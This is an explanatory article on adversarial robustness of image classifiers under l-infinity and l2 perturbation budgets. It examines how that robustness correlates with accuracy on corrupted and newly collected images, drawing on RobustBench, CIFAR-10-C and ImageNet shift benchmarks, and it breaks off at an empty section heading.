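# How l-infinity and l2 adversarial robustness relate to distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection

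## How robustness, distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection are measured

An image classifier takes in an image's pixel values, scores each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. They are usually evaluated by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images they label correctly. These test images come from the same collection as the training images.

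A network with high clean accuracy can still do badly on altered or unfamiliar pictures. Adversarial robustness is resistance to changes that are too small for a person to notice but are chosen to change the network's answer. Under distribution shift, the pictures show the familiar classes but come from another source, are in another artistic style, or carry blur or snow. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging pictures that belong to none of the network's classes, for which no label is right. All three concern how a network behaves away from its training data. Whether a model that improves on one also improves on the others is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how one measures each.

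Most of the evidence comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*). ImageNet has over a million photographs, usually in 1,000 classes.

### Small changes in two norms

Write an image as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, with correct class y. An adversarial perturbation is another list of d numbers, δ, that an attacker adds to x. By the definition of Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public collection of robust models, δ succeeds if the highest-scoring class for x + δ is not y and δ belongs to a permitted set. That set is nearly always a ball: every δ whose norm, or size, is at most some budget ε. (Researchers also study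 rotations, colour changes and other attacks that no such ball describes.)

The l-infinity norm of a perturbation δ is its largest absolute entry, max |δᵢ|. The l2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The usual l-infinity budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of the 256 brightness levels, and 4/255 on ImageNet. The usual l2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Researchers settled on these budgets because changes that small should not change the true label.

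On CIFAR-10, neither the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 nor the l2 ball of radius 0.5 contains the other. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. A perturbation that changes all of them by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity budget, but its l2 norm is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is about three and a half times the l2 budget. An l2 attacker can change a single value by 0.5, such as the red value of one pixel, which is about sixteen times the change the l-infinity budget allows.

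The overlap is also limited. An attacker who moves values by the full 8/255 while keeping the Euclidean length of the change under 0.5 can change only 254 of the 3,072 values, about 8%. Spreading the 0.5 evenly over the whole image moves each value by only 2.3/255. A model that resists faint changes across the whole image may not resist strong changes in a few places.

### Adversarial training

The standard way to make a network robust is to attack it while it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as a min-max problem. Let θ stand for the network's weights, S for the permitted set, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network does worse on an example. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average of L(θ, x, y) small. Adversarial training looks for

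min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over images and labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the most damaging permitted change to this image, for the network as it stands. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem, which is to choose weights that keep even that worst-case loss low.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so training uses an approximation. The simplest method takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, then shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and whenever a step leaves the ball, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Each step of an l-infinity attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so all values move equally far, whereas each step of an l2 attack follows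 the gradient itself, so values that affect the loss more move further. The trainer then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary ones, and repeats the process.

PGD might get stuck at a poor local maximum and miss worse perturbations. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations but at very similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks seldom miss much worse perturbations, though it doesn't rule out isolated ones that gradients fail to find.

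Robustness of this kind lowers clean accuracy, by an amount that depends on the norm. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested two CIFAR-10 models from the same developers. The l-infinity model had 87.03% clean accuracy and 49.25% robust accuracy at 8/255. The l2 model had 90.83% clean accuracy and 69.24% robust accuracy at 0.5. These figures suggest that the l2 task is easier. Any comparison of l2 and l-infinity models at these customary budgets therefore varies both the shape of the perturbation ball and the difficulty of the task, and either could be the reason if l2 models do better under distribution shift.

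### Why attacks give only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. Computing it exactly is intractable in general; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Researchers instead estimate it by running attacks and counting the images that the model still classifies correctly. This estimate is an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where the others failed. Certification methods give a lower bound by counting the images for which they can prove that no permitted perturbation causes a misclassification, but this bound is often far too low, especially for networks whose training did not include the certification.

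Weak attacks have repeatedly led researchers to overestimate robustness. PGD usually changes the input to increase the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy against a cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% against a stronger combination of attacks.

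AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines four attacks. The first is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size, which starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints, the attack halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stalled. The second attack runs the same algorithm on a different loss, which is the gap between the scores of the correct class and a rival class, divided by another gap between scores. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so rescaling them no longer weakens the attack. This attack targets nine rival classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the shortest perturbation that crosses into another class rather than searching inside a ball. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches randomly over changes to the image, with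 5,000 queries to the model.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The attacks need to vary because some models defeat one kind almost completely. In the most extreme case in Croce and Hein's results, a model had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under the score-ratio attack. Across 49 models with published robustness figures, AutoAttack gave a lower figure for all but one. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. One model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. Differences this large would make correlations between self-reported robust accuracy and other measures unreliable.

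AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a model for which it gave 18.50%, but restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered this to 7.40%. The problem was detectable because an attack that doesn't use gradients beat the attacks that do, which suggests that the gradients were misleading. The software now prints a warning when this happens, and RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy for each model, including results from attacks that outsiders have tailored to that model.

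### Distribution shift

In a distribution shift, the classes stay the same but the images change. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known tests of artificial shifts, ImageNet-C and the smaller CIFAR-10-C. Both consist of existing test images altered by 15 corruptions from four families (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each applied at five strengths.

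Corruption robustness is the average probability of a correct answer over images and over corruptions chosen without reference to the model, whereas adversarial robustness is measured in the worst case, over changes fitted to the model. Corruptions are also usually much larger than the changes an attack is allowed to make. For example, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of roughly 5.5, eleven times the l2 budget of 0.5. Since most corrupted images lie far outside the l2 ball, a model's robustness inside it doesn't logically determine how well the model will classify them.

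Tests of natural shift use new photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, called ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1. They followed the original process as closely as they could, using the same sources and the same instructions to labellers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2 and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1. The paper attributes the drops to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting to the old test sets.

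CINIC-10, introduced in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10* (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018), combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Its test portion holds 90,000 images, of which 20,000 come from CIFAR-10 (the entire test set and 10,000 training images). Because of this overlap, accuracy on the whole portion is bound to correlate somewhat with CIFAR-10 accuracy, and only the 70,000 ImageNet images test for distribution shift.

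Other datasets differ more from ImageNet. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues built *ObjectNet* by paying people to photograph household objects at home, with randomly chosen backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. They wanted to remove spurious features, which are cues such as a typical background that go with a class without defining it. Performance dropped by 40 to 45%. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

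Comparing models on ImageNet-A requires more care. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected photographs and removed those that ResNet-50 classified correctly. This reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 80. People classify about 90% of the remaining images correctly, by the paper's estimate. But because of the filter, models with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 (about 76%) get almost none of them right, as Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) found in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Adversarially trained ImageNet models tend to be in that group. For instance, the l-infinity model in Croce and Hein's tests had 63.4% clean accuracy. When scores are all close to zero, they vary too little to show much of a correlation.

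### New classes

OOD detection differs from handling distribution shift because the image belongs to none of the training classes. Some papers, such as *The Many Faces of Robustness*, also use "out-of-distribution" for paintings of known classes. A good classifier should label a car in heavy snow as "car", preferably with high confidence. If it was trained only on animals and vehicles, it should have low confidence on an image of a house number, whatever label it gives. A network that became less confident on all unfamiliar images would be of some use as a detector but would handle shift poorly.

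Croce and colleagues use three datasets as unknown images for CIFAR-10 models. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 in format and subject but has different classes. The Street View House Numbers set (SVHN) contains cropped digits. The Describable Textures Dataset, from *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013), contains images of surfaces that fill the frame, with labels drawn from 47 adjectives. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues object to test images that look nothing like the training images, because a detector may rely on their unusual local statistics and ignore their content. By that standard, CIFAR-100 is the most demanding of the three.

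| Test set | What it contains | Size | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10 test images with 15 corruptions at 5 strengths | 10,000 images, 75 versions each | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| CIFAR-10.1 | New images from the source of CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | Recht and colleagues |
| CINIC-10 | Shrunken ImageNet photographs mixed with CIFAR-10 | 90,000 in the test portion | Darlow and colleagues |
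| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation images with the same corruptions | 50,000 images, 75 versions each | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ImageNet-V2 | A repeat of the ImageNet collection process | 10,000 | Recht and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, 200 classes | 7,500 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ImageNet-R | Art, toys and other renditions, 200 classes | 30,000 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
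| ObjectNet | Objects at random angles and on random backgrounds | 50,000; 113 of 313 classes shared with ImageNet | Barbu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 (unknown inputs) | Small colour images of 100 other classes | 600 per class | Darlow and colleagues |
| SVHN (unknown inputs) | Digits from street-view photographs | 26,032 in the test portion | *Weight Scope Alignment* |
| Textures (unknown inputs) | Surfaces and patterns | 5,640 | *Describing Textures in the Wild* |

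A detector needs a score that tends to be high for known classes and low for unknown ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest such score, the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the network's outputs for each class into probabilities that add up to 1, and the detector uses the largest as its score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general baseline that is not trivial to beat.

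A classifier's top probability is a poor measure of confidence if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, its top probability averaged 91%. The top probability can still be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs if in-distribution images score even higher.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a network gives three known images confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two unknown images 0.65 and 0.4. There are six ways to pair a known image with an unknown one, and the known image scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.65, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving all the confidences would not change the AUROC, because it depends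 only on their order. A model whose confidences are all too low or too high can therefore still have a high AUROC.

### Putting a number on the relation

Given robust accuracy and a second measure, such as accuracy on ImageNet-V2, for many models, one can plot a point for each model and fit a line. R-squared is the share of the vertical variation that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. R-squared does not show whether the line rises or falls, and it depends on which models are included. A set of models that all have robust accuracies between 55% and 60% may show a low R-squared even when a wider set would show an obvious trend. Rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and measures how closely the two orders agree, from +1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. This makes it less sensitive to curved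 relations and to a few extreme points.

Neither number measures whether models keep their accuracy under the shift. All the models lost accuracy on ImageNet-V2, even though their ranking was almost the same as on ImageNet.

Clean accuracy complicates matters further. Models with higher clean accuracy usually do better under shift as well, and if robust accuracy happens to rise with clean accuracy in some collection, it will correlate with accuracy under shift whether or not robustness contributes anything. Taori and colleagues deal with this through effective robustness. They fit a curve β to standard models, predicting accuracy under shift from clean accuracy, and subtract the prediction from what a model actually achieves:

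effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(clean accuracy).

Recht and colleagues' line predicts CIFAR-10.1 accuracy as 1.69 × clean accuracy − 72.7, in percentage points. An imaginary model with 90% clean accuracy should therefore get 79.4% on CIFAR-10.1. If it gets 81%, its effective robustness is +1.6 points. Another model with 95% clean accuracy should get about 87.9%. If it gets 86%, its effective robustness is −1.9 points, even though it labels more of the new images correctly than the first model. The line can't hold everywhere, because it predicts a negative accuracy for any model with clean accuracy below 43%. Taori and colleagues rescale the accuracies before fitting, which keeps the predictions between 0 and 100%.

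A model can also have positive effective robustness even though the intervention lowered its accuracy under shift, so Taori and colleagues pair the measure with relative robustness, the change in accuracy under shift compared with the same model without the intervention. A result in *The Many Faces of Robustness* shows why the gap between ordinary and shifted performance isn't enough on its own. L-infinity adversarial training shrank the difference between error on ImageNet-R and error on ordinary images of the same classes from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because error rose more on ordinary images, from 7.9% to 25.1%, than on ImageNet-R, where it rose from 63.9% to 68.6%.

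The conclusions these measurements support depend on where the models came from. A collection of published models covers a wide range of methods, so a practitioner can use a correlation across it to predict how a model of that general sort will behave. The correlation doesn't identify the cause, because the models differ in architecture, training data and recipe all at once. Extra training data, for example, can raise both clean and robust accuracy. In a controlled experiment, the researcher trains networks that differ only in the norm or the size of the attack, so a difference in outcome has a known cause. That finding may hold only for the architecture and dataset tested.

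A theorem holds whenever its assumptions are met, so the usual limitations are that real images and networks may not meet them or that the guarantee may be too small to matter. For example, the geometry above shows that any perturbation with a Euclidean length of at most 8/255 also lies inside the l-infinity ball of that radius, so perfect l-infinity robustness at 8/255 implies perfect l2 robustness at 8/255 for any network. But 8/255 is about 0.03, well below the l2 budget in use, which is 0.5.

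## Accuracy under distribution shift across the RobustBench models

RobustBench, the public collection of robust models, has a leaderboard, where Croce and colleagues publish each submitted model's results on the standard tests, and a library, the Model Zoo, which offers many of the networks for download. The library is the useful part for studying distribution shift, because anyone can run the same networks on corrupted or newly collected images and see whether the more robust ones do better.

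### What the collection contains

RobustBench has three entry rules, meant to exclude models that defeat the standard attacks without being much more robust. First, a classifier must have usable gradients with respect to its input. Some defences round pixel values to a few levels, so a tiny change to the image usually doesn't change the output. The gradient is then zero, and attacks that follow it fail. Second, the classifier must be deterministic. If it has random components, the same image may get different labels on different runs, and the definition of robust accuracy has to change. Third, it may not run an optimization loop at test time, for instance to search for a cleaned-up version of the image before labelling it, because attackers can't easily compute gradients through such a loop.

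Croce and colleagues concede that these rules could bias the collection and discourage work on the excluded methods, such as randomization, which can provide provable guarantees. Entrants also need a public paper and normally have to share the trained network, and the organisers rerun the evaluation. The random seed hardly affects the result. When they repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four models, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was below 0.02 percentage points.

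The 2021 analysis uses 39 l-infinity models and 17 l2 models for CIFAR-10. All of them are ResNets or WideResNets. A ResNet is a common type of image network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, and a WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels per layer. A WideResNet-70-16, for example, has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as the basic design. Some developers aimed for small networks or training that used little compute rather than the highest robust accuracy, and one group fitted the size of the attack to each training image.

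Robust accuracy ranges from 41% to 67% among the l-infinity models and from 66% to 82% among the l2 models. Defences with almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack, such as one at 0.26%, appear on the leaderboard but not in the library. The shift analysis therefore compares moderately robust models with very robust ones, with a single standard model at 0% robust accuracy for reference.

### The cost in clean accuracy

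The l-infinity models were more robust than the standard model but had lower clean accuracy. The best of them had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% clean accuracy, compared with 0% and 94.78% for the standard model. The best l2 model had 82.32% robust accuracy with no apparent loss of clean accuracy, which at 95.74% was about a percentage point higher than the standard model's.

But those two networks also differ in size and training data. The l2 model is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with images from outside CIFAR-10, while the standard model is a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 trained without them. The same developers' l2 model trained without outside images had 92.41% clean accuracy, and no other l2 model in the 2021 collection reached the standard model's 94.78%.

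As of May 2026, the top l-infinity entry in Croce and colleagues' Model Zoo was a WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. The top l2 entry had 84.97% robust and 95.54% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also ranks the same l-infinity model first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a different model first, with 75.28% robust accuracy, but it uses AutoAttack alone, and the Model Zoo lists that model at 73.10%.

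The top l-infinity and l2 entries still fall on opposite sides of the old baseline of 94.78%, but each by only about a point. Other l-infinity models now exceed that baseline. Two in the Model Zoo combine a robust network with a more accurate one and get just over 95% clean accuracy, with robust accuracies of 68% and 70%. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Their l-infinity model, which is not in the Model Zoo, has 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. Their best l2 model has 97.00% clean and 86.06% robust accuracy.

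Beating 94.78% is no longer impressive, however, because the best standard CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 99.5% accuracy. A fairer test is to compare each robust model with a standard model of the same architecture, which Bunzel could do exactly for 41 l-infinity and nine l2 models. The l-infinity models were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average, and the l2 models 4.0 points. All 50 were less accurate than their standard counterparts, with a smallest gap of 2.18 points for the l-infinity models and 0.84 for the l2 models. The l2 model with 95.74% is 0.40 points more accurate than its reference, but that reference is a smaller network, a WideResNet-40-8, because no one had published a standard result for the l2 model's architecture.

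Both l-infinity and l2 robustness lower clean accuracy at the usual perturbation budgets, and l-infinity robustness lowers it more. The difference is shrinking as training improves. For a WideResNet-70-16 trained with the same recipe in both norms, the l2 model's clean accuracy was 5.6 points higher in a 2020 version without outside data and 2.3 points higher in a 2023 version. For Wu and colleagues' larger transformer, the difference was 2.1 points after equally long training.

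### The shift analysis

Croce and colleagues ran the Model Zoo networks on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, the corrupted, re-collected and ImageNet-based relatives of CIFAR-10. They plotted each network's accuracy on these images, with no attack, against its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself. Accuracy under shift rose with robust accuracy on all three datasets, for l-infinity and l2 models alike. (Robust accuracy under shift also followed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is a separate matter.)

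Accuracy under distribution shift could rise with robustness among robust models even if all of them did worse than the standard model. Croce and colleagues mention an improvement over standard training only for CIFAR-10-C, where it was significant, particularly for l2 models. For CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, they report only the correlation.

The paper presents all these results as scatter plots without fitted lines or coefficients, so it establishes the direction of the relation but not its strength. Small differences on CIFAR-10.1 would be hard to interpret anyway, because with 2,000 images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

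### Corrupted images in numbers

RobustBench has better figures for corruptions. Its separate CIFAR-10-C leaderboard ranks models by their average accuracy over all corruption types and strengths, and it had 23 entries in August 2025. Six of these are WideResNet-70-16s from two training recipes, one published in October 2020 and the other in March 2021. They allow a comparison of l-infinity and l2 training with nearly everything else held fixed.

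| Model | Outside data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (in its own norm) | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-28-10 | no | 94.78% | 0% | 73.46% |
| l-infinity, 2020 recipe | no | 85.29% | 57.14% | 76.37% |
| l-infinity, 2020 recipe | yes | 91.10% | 65.87% | 81.84% |
| l-infinity, 2021 recipe | yes | 92.23% | 66.56% | 82.82% |
| l2, 2020 recipe | no | 90.90% | 74.50% | 84.90% |
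| l2, 2020 recipe | yes | 94.74% | 80.53% | 87.68% |
| l2, 2021 recipe | yes | 95.74% | 82.32% | 88.23% |

All six robust models beat the standard model on corrupted images. The weakest wins by 2.9 points despite having 9.5 points lower clean accuracy, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage. The standard model's smaller size might explain a little of the gap, but its accuracy drops 21 points between clean and corrupted images, while the robust models drop 6 to 9.5. A difference that large is good evidence that adversarial training itself improves accuracy on CIFAR-10-C on average.

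The l2 models are 5.4 to 8.5 points more accurate on corrupted images than their l-infinity counterparts. Their higher clean accuracy accounts for roughly two thirds of that lead, but not the rest. For example, the l2 model without outside data and the l-infinity model with outside data, both from 2020, have almost the same clean accuracy (90.90% and 91.10%), but the l2 model is 3.1 points more accurate on corrupted images. Determining whether the shape of the l2 ball or the size of the attack is responsible would require experiments that vary the two separately.

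Models trained for corruptions do better still. The best l2 model is only twelfth on this leaderboard. NoisyMix, which combines altered training images with injected noise, ties for first place at 92.78% with an ensemble of heavily pruned networks. It does so without outside data or a large network (it uses a WideResNet-28-4), and its clean accuracy is 96.73%. AugMix, an older method that trains on blends of several altered copies of each image, gets 89.09% with its best network.

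These methods provide almost no protection against adversarial attacks. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured 1.00% robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks for the pruned ensemble at the top of the corruption leaderboard. A model can therefore be excellent on corrupted images without being adversarially robust, and anyone who cares only about corruptions can improve a model with less compute than l2 or l-infinity training requires.

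Adversarial training may still improve accuracy when combined with data augmentation. A small ResNet trained with a simplified AugMix scores 86.60% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding a form of adversarial training that limits perturbations by an approximate measure of visual similarity, rather than by l2 or l-infinity size, raises this to 88.53%.

### Differences between corruptions

The average over CIFAR-10-C hides large differences between corruptions. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) gives separate results by corruption for a ResNet-18 with different kinds of training. L2 adversarial training raised accuracy from 47.1% to 83.4% under Gaussian noise, from 60.1% to 86.4% under shot noise (the speckle typical of dim light), and from 76.7% to 89.9% on pixelated images. For motion blur, defocus blur and snow, the gains were between 3 and 4 points. A large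 part of the improvement in average accuracy therefore comes from noise, on which the standard model did very poorly.

Training with random noise worked about as well as l2 adversarial training. The same network, trained with Gaussian noise on half of its images, was better than the l2 model on both kinds of noise, as expected, since Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. It was also within about two points of the l2 model on pixelation, snow and both blurs, where it had no such advantage. This makes it doubtful that corruption accuracy depends on using worst-case perturbations, rather than just on training with perturbed images.

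Training for l-infinity robustness greatly reduces accuracy on some corruptions. In the Model Zoo documentation, Croce and colleagues test four models on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog. The standard model gets 74.4% right, while three l-infinity models get 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The l-infinity model that does best here is the least robust of the three. The CIFAR-10-C average is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model for foggy images, and robust accuracy is a worse one.

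The average gain on CIFAR-10 does not reappear on ImageNet. The Model Zoo's ImageNet-C table has only one adversarially trained model, an l-infinity WideResNet-50-2, which scores 36.09% against 39.48% for a standard ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy is also about 8 points lower. One model is limited evidence, but it is a reason not to treat the CIFAR-10 result as a general property of l-infinity training.

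### Clean accuracy as the rival explanation

The comparison with the standard model and the trend among robust models need separate explanations. Adversarial training clearly changes how a network copes with noise, but that doesn't show that greater robustness is the reason adversarially trained networks with higher robust accuracy do better under shift.

Croce and colleagues remark that improvements in robust accuracy often came with improvements in clean accuracy. Straight lines fitted to the clean and robust accuracies in their tables slope upwards for both groups of models, with an R-squared of about 0.50 for the 39 l-infinity models and about 0.69 for the 17 l2 models. Clean accuracy could therefore account for some or all of the trend under shift.

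This is compatible with the trade-off described earlier. Making a given network robust lowers its clean accuracy, but published models also differ in how much data and computation their developers used, and more of either raises both accuracies. The 13 of the 39 l-infinity models that used outside data average 89.2% clean and 60.3% robust accuracy, against 85.8% and 53.7% for the other 26. These gaps understate the role of data, because RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, and several of the 26 trained on about a million of them.

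Wu and colleagues found the same thing within one architecture. A transformer trained on CIFAR-10 alone had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy against a PGD attack. When nine tenths of the training images came from an image generator, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Using a larger network and five times as many passes over the data raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.76% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%.

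The corruption leaderboard provides some evidence that clean accuracy matters more than robust accuracy for performance on corrupted images. In the 2020 l-infinity recipe, adding outside data raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points, clean accuracy by 5.8 and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 5.5. In the l2 version, the gains were 6.0, 3.8 and 2.8. If robustness were driving the improvement on corrupted images, one would expect the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy to narrow as robust accuracy rose, but it widened slightly in both cases.

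Two other l-infinity entries on the leaderboard come close to isolating the effect of clean accuracy. Both are WideResNet-34-10s trained without outside data, with robust accuracies of 57.81% and 58.04%. The first is 3.4 points more accurate on clean images (88.71% against 85.32%) and 3.3 points more accurate on CIFAR-10-C. Across all five of the leaderboard's l-infinity models, clean accuracy accounts for 99% of the variation in corruption accuracy and robust accuracy for 76%. Five models is a very small sample, and the 76% partly reflects the correlation between robust and clean accuracy.

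Clean accuracy also predicts accuracy under shift well in larger samples. For adversarially trained l-infinity models, Li and colleagues fitted accuracy under shift to clean accuracy alone and got an R-squared of 0.97 on both CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, and 0.98 on the average of the corruptions. Robust accuracy can therefore explain very little of the remaining variation. Robustness may still matter for particular corruptions, since the fits for impulse noise (0.44) and contrast (0.70) were much looser.

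Another limitation is that the models are all ResNets and WideResNets, among which clean and robust accuracy may be more closely correlated than in other collections. The Model Zoo has since added transformers, and one of them has 91.73% clean accuracy but only 57.58% robust accuracy, whereas a WideResNet with nearly the same clean accuracy (92.23%) has 66.56% robust accuracy. Models like these would help separate the two explanations, but the 2021 plots predate them.

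*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) covers far more architectures, with 6,466 adversarially trained networks from one design space. At the highest corruption strength, the rank correlation between robust accuracy and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was fairly high for every corruption except contrast. The trend is therefore not limited to the few dozen networks in RobustBench. But a design that learns CIFAR-10 better will usually have both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy. These correlations don't adjust for clean accuracy, so they also leave unclear how much of the trend it explains.

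## Accuracy on natural shifts across ImageNet models

Among robust CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy explains nearly all the differences in accuracy under shift. ImageNet allows a harder test of whether robustness adds anything beyond clean accuracy, because researchers have published hundreds of ImageNet models and collected several kinds of new photographs to test them on. Taori and colleagues ran 204 models under 213 test conditions. These include 78 standard models, 86 built with a robustness technique (such as adversarial training, data augmentation or a modified architecture), and 30 trained on far more data than the usual ImageNet training set.

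### A baseline from standard models

Taori and colleagues test models on seven natural shifts. Four use images from another source: ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. Two more measure consistency on the same videos. A model passes on a video only if it correctly labels the chosen frame and all of the similar-looking frames around it (up to 20). The last is ImageNet-A, on which robustness techniques made little difference.

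For each test, they converted every accuracy a to log(a / (1 − a)) and fitted a line to the standard models as the baseline for effective robustness. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is a larger gain than going from 50% to 55%. The fit is almost perfect for ImageNet-V2 (R-squared rounds to 1.00) and good for ObjectNet and the ImageNet-Vid frames (0.95 each). It is weaker for the YTBB frames (0.83), probably because YTBB's categories match ImageNet's poorly. For the consistency tests, the line uses accuracy on the single frames as the predictor, which isolates the effect of neighbouring frames.

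### Where adversarially trained models fall

On ImageNet-V2, adversarially trained models are almost on the line. Two l-infinity ResNet-50s have effective robustness of +0.53 points (trained at 4/255) and +1.35 points (trained at 8/255). Six models trained for l2 robustness, using adversarial training combined with random noise, range from −0.45 to +0.23. These deviations are minor, since standard models also differ from the line by up to about a point. The model at +1.35 has only 47.9% clean accuracy, against 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50, so it would be a poor choice for labelling new photographs.

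For ObjectNet, Taori and colleagues plot the models without listing their effective robustness. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, report accuracies that allow a rough estimate, by pairing each robust model with a standard one of equal clean accuracy:

- An adversarially trained ResNet-152 (72.4% clean) gets 13.0% on ObjectNet, and a standard VGG19 (72.2%) gets 13.4%.
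- An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network (78.1% clean), gets 17.7%, and a standard ResNet-152 (78.2%) gets 20.0%.

This suggests an effective robustness between zero and about −2 points, possibly because adversarially trained models rely more on backgrounds. The estimate is rough because standard models with the same clean accuracy can differ by almost 5 points on ObjectNet.

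Models trained against l2 or l-infinity attacks do better on the video tests, averaging +6.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-Vid consistency and +4.9 on YTBB consistency. Their predictions change less from frame to frame than expected from their accuracy on single frames. But they start from a lower accuracy, and the robust ResNet-50s still average 8.5 points below an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-Vid consistency and 0.7 points below it on YTBB. On single YTBB frames, an l2 and an l-infinity ResNet-50 both have an effective robustness of +6.4 points, so the norm makes no visible difference.

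Some adversarially trained models are clearly more accurate than standard ones on ImageNet-R and on ImageNet-Sketch, a similar collection of black-and-white sketches, which Taori and colleagues analyse separately. On ImageNet-R, a network trained with PGD, with added layers that smooth its internal features, has an effective robustness of +22.7 points and is 5.7 points more accurate than its standard counterpart. A model trained with AdvProp, which uses adversarial images alongside ordinary ones, has the highest ImageNet-R accuracy among models trained without extra data, at 57.8%.

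### Why gains on synthetic tests did not carry over

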